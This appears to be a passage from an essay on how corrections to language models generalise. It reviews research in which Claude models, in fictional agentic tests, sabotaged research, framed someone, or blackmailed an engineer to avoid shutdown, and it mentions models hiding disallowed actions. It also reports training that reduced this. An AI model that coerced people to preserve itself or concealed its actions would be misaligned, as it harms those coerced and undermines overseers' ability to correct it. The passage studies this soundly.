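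Lang and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour emerged when the people rating language models had limited time or information. Since then, there has been more for raters to miss. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, although he doesn't trace this to ratings. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team at Anthropic is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity. If that works well enough, developers could check some of what raters can't see, but they would still have to interpret what they found.

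### Does a correction carry over to new situations?

Even an accurate correction helps only if the model applies it beyond the case at hand. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a serious fault in Anthropic's models. In fictional tests, a model pursuing a strong goal would sometimes sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

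These models knew what people would think of their actions. In one example, a model wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage could be considered blackmail, but did it anyway because being decommissioned would end its work. This is good evidence for MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring, as far as behaviour can show it.

Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in the training. Almost all the examples meant to teach Claude 4 models good behaviour were ordinary conversations, but in the tests the models acted on their own with software tools. In these unfamiliar situations, the models seem to have fallen back on pretraining, treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model had learned from human text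 both what people object to and how fictional machines ignore those objections.

The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved on average across the three tests. Tokens are the words and word pieces that a model reads.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations very like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
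| The same, with more explanation of its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the right behaviour in situations much like the tests, but the improvement was small. Selecting examples with Anthropic's model for predicting human preferences worked even worse, and the researchers think that model was bad at evaluating behaviour in this setting. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. Although the advice in the last row was about someone else's dilemma, training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehaviour.

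Giving reasons addresses the problem of means and ends from the mug and plastic cup example. An AI that learns only to refuse blackmail in stories about being shut down has learned little about other situations, but an explanation of why deceiving or coercing people is wrong applies to many of them.

Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the advice itself, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. So a model that often misbehaved could produce the reasoning that corrected it when given the right text. This supports Barnett's side of the dispute. The model's knowledge of ethics didn't make it behave well, but developers could use that knowledge to change its behaviour with a small amount of training.

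These results call for caution because all three tests are fictional, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. They also don't fully understand why several of their methods work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on examples resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, so the blackmail test alone would have suggested that the fault was gone. But in situations far from those examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

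In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests could already measure, and a developer who wants to correct a fault nobody has described yet has no such test.

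In December 2026, Lindsey still thought that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes. Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that spread widely after others had failed, by trying many versions against tests they already had. They could not have predicted from the content of a correction how far it would spread. A person who corrects a language model knows even less about how far the correction spreads, since she usually sees only what the model does next.

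### Whose values does the model bring?

A language model still needs a model of humans before its first correction, but pretraining provides one from text people wrote, which is much easier than writing one by hand. Needing values to understand corrections therefore causes little trouble for ordinary corrections, much as it causes little trouble for a new employee who grew up among people. But the assumptions in that model of humans come from the people who wrote the text, and the person making the correction may not share their outlook.

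After pretraining, the raters' preferences matter too. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with one reward function, partly because a company's written policy sometimes guides the raters' choices. The ratings then reflect the raters' understanding of what the company wants. Kutasov and colleagues gave Anthropic more direct influence by having Claude rewrite its advice to fit the constitution. People outside the company can at least read such a document and object to it, which they can hardly do with assumptions scattered through billions of pages.

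If raters follow their own preferences instead, the formula can combine them badly. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 more to them than B, and the other 30% strongly prefer B, which is worth 5 more to them. With β at 1, A will win about 51% of the comparisons:

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 ≈ 0.51

A reward model that assumes a single rater will therefore score A slightly higher, even though B is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 more when averaged over everyone. The 30% could shift the result by rating more answers, but if everyone else does the same, the share of ratings favoring A stays at 51%. They would do better if the model tracked who was correcting it and used its knowledge of people to infer what that person wanted.
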